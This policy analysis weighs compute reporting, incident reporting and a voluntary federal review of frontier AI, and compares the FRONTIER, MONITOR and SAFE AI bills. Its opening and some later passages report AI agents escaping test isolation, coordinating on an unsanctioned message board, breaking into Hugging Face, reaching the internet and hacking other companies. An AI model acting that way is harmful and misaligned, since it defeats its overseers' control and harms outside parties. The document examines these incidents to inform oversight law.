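In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

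Compute reporting would almost certainly not have warned officials about this, because the number of FLOPs used to train a model doesn't depend on how well its developer later isolates it. The 2024 proposal also covered security measures and red-team test results, so a well-chosen question might have revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment. But an official would first have had to think to ask how thousands of agents might communicate during a test, and companies would then have had 30 days to answer.

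When Australia's Medicare portal was breached, the main information failure was that the Australian government heard about it late. A report on training compute would have gone to Washington and would not have shortened the delay. Prompt incident reporting would have helped more, provided the agency receiving the report passed it on to Australia.

California already had a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, so the definition of an incident matters as well as the deadline. Khan warns that definitions can take years. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and four years later the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

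Compute reporting would have been more useful in September. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. If the compute used to train that model was above the threshold and the 2024 rule had been in force, officials would probably have known about the model and could have asked how OpenAI was keeping it off the internet.

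They still might not have learned about the internet access or the pause until OpenAI told them. A quarterly notice could easily omit an eleven-day pause. A cloud firm's records might have shown a sudden drop in use, but that could also mean a run had finished or a machine had failed.

These cases support incident reporting more strongly than compute reporting, since a FLOP total gives officials no information about an agent's escape. A compute threshold can still help them learn of an escape, because a law such as California's can use one to specify who must report incidents.

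### The case for the voluntary approach

Supporters of the framework can point out that capability tests measure dangerous abilities directly. For example, officials can watch a model break into a well-defended network during a test, and training records could not show them that it has this ability.

This argument's weakness is the quality of the tests. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece that favours licensing private organisations to verify AI safety, observes that researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model but "still can't say when we've tested enough". This objection applies less to the order's test than to a general safety test, because a successful cyberattack is easy to recognise. But a failed attack is harder to interpret, since better prompting might have made it succeed.

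Cooperation can also give officials information that a reporting rule would not. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and the models' capabilities before the launch. Khan notes that the government lacks the access to models, the latest methods and the developers' own experts that it needs for frontier evaluations, all of which companies can supply. A company that felt under attack might answer a compulsory questionnaire accurately but volunteer nothing else.

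This is a good reason to keep the voluntary review, but it does little to justify rejecting compute reporting, since a government can have both. It is also hard to tell how much of the current cooperation comes from goodwill and how much from the export controls on Anthropic.

Some libertarians welcome self-regulation for its own sake. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, calls the companies' September agreement "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, though he thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who want a federal law, were also fairly positive about the order itself. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they described agreement among industry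 and safety experts that the 30-day review was "an important step", but added that many people were asking whether the law could keep up.

Another defence is that state laws such as California's SB 53 already cover the largest runs. This is partly right, but those laws do not require companies to announce training runs in advance. The reports they do require go to state agencies, which have no classified intelligence and no authority over national defence.

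The defence also depends on those laws surviving the administration's attempts to override them. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, supports replacing state rules with a single federal law because he considers a patchwork costly and confusing. Khan replies, in effect, that if Congress cancelled the state laws before federal standards and tests were ready, developers would for a time face neither. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was operating.

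### Three bills before Congress

Several of the companies that accepted the voluntary framework have asked for firmer rules. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic wants an agency able to test frontier models and block dangerous ones, while Google prefers a government-supervised, industry-funded body to which developers would certify their own models. Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier AI, none of which is yet law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

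| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | July version in committee; Trahan has since revised it | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations in the July version | None mentioned by Hashim and colleagues | None mentioned by Hashim and colleagues |
| Reports on training | Large developers register (July version) | None mentioned by Hashim and colleagues | None mentioned by Hashim and colleagues, but government evaluators would work inside companies |
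| Limits on capability growth | None in the July version, though emergency orders could suspend development | None mentioned by Hashim and colleagues | CAISI could require them |
| Who evaluates | Licensed independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators |

Of the three, only the FRONTIER Act has a published compute threshold that is easy to examine. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, seven weeks after a discussion draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the introduced version as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

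The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts compute from every stage of training, as California does. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must then report critical safety incidents, which include "loss of control" of a model even if no one is hurt. There is a strong case that the Hugging Face break-in would have counted, though the bill does not define loss of control.

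Only "large" developers would have to register. These are companies that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company must meet both conditions, so a laboratory that spent several billion dollars before it sold anything would not have to register. Officials would learn from registration which large companies had crossed the threshold, but they would learn much less about those companies' plans than under the 2024 proposal.

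The new regulator could raise the compute threshold as frontier models use more compute, but could not lower it to cover dangerous models trained with less. The July bill has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a smaller model.

According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version would have had large developers report catastrophic risks from their models, including models used only by their own staff. The Commerce Secretary could have suspended a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would have lasted up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding, and the developer could have appealed to the courts. Federal officials would have had no other way to restrict a model on those grounds, which addresses much of Conner's complaint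 about improvised powers.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, whose announcement Targeted News Service carried on 3 December, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. That would remove any doubt about whether participation is voluntary, but approval would still come after training. In September, Schiff had shown interest in oversight that starts earlier. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and called for the law to require them.

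The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside each company to test models before internal or external deployment. This would do more to address internal use than a compute report could, because the evaluators would see the model and how its developer planned to use it. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself" and refers to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies.

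The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that directly addresses how fast AI improves. Under it, CAISI could make companies set and obey limits on the growth of their models' capabilities, or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of those inputs, so this wording could probably support a cap on training compute or a limit on its yearly growth. The same wording could equally support limits on how much research a company hands over to AI. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

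A limit on capability growth would have to rely on some measurement, and both compute and benchmarks have known faults. A narrower bill from Rep. Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would start by having CAISI track how well AI systems do AI research. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development.

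Opponents of such limits will say that China would catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a slowdown in the United States would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms and models to steal. This is plausible as long as Chinese developers depend on American work. But Chinese companies could still catch up if they slowed down less than American ones, so the argument only partly answers the objection.

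Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act's timetable its biggest problem. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If training efficiency triples each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will by then take only about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers almost immediately, but until the other measures began, officials would probably still rely on companies, whistleblowers and reports under state laws to identify models that might require using those powers.
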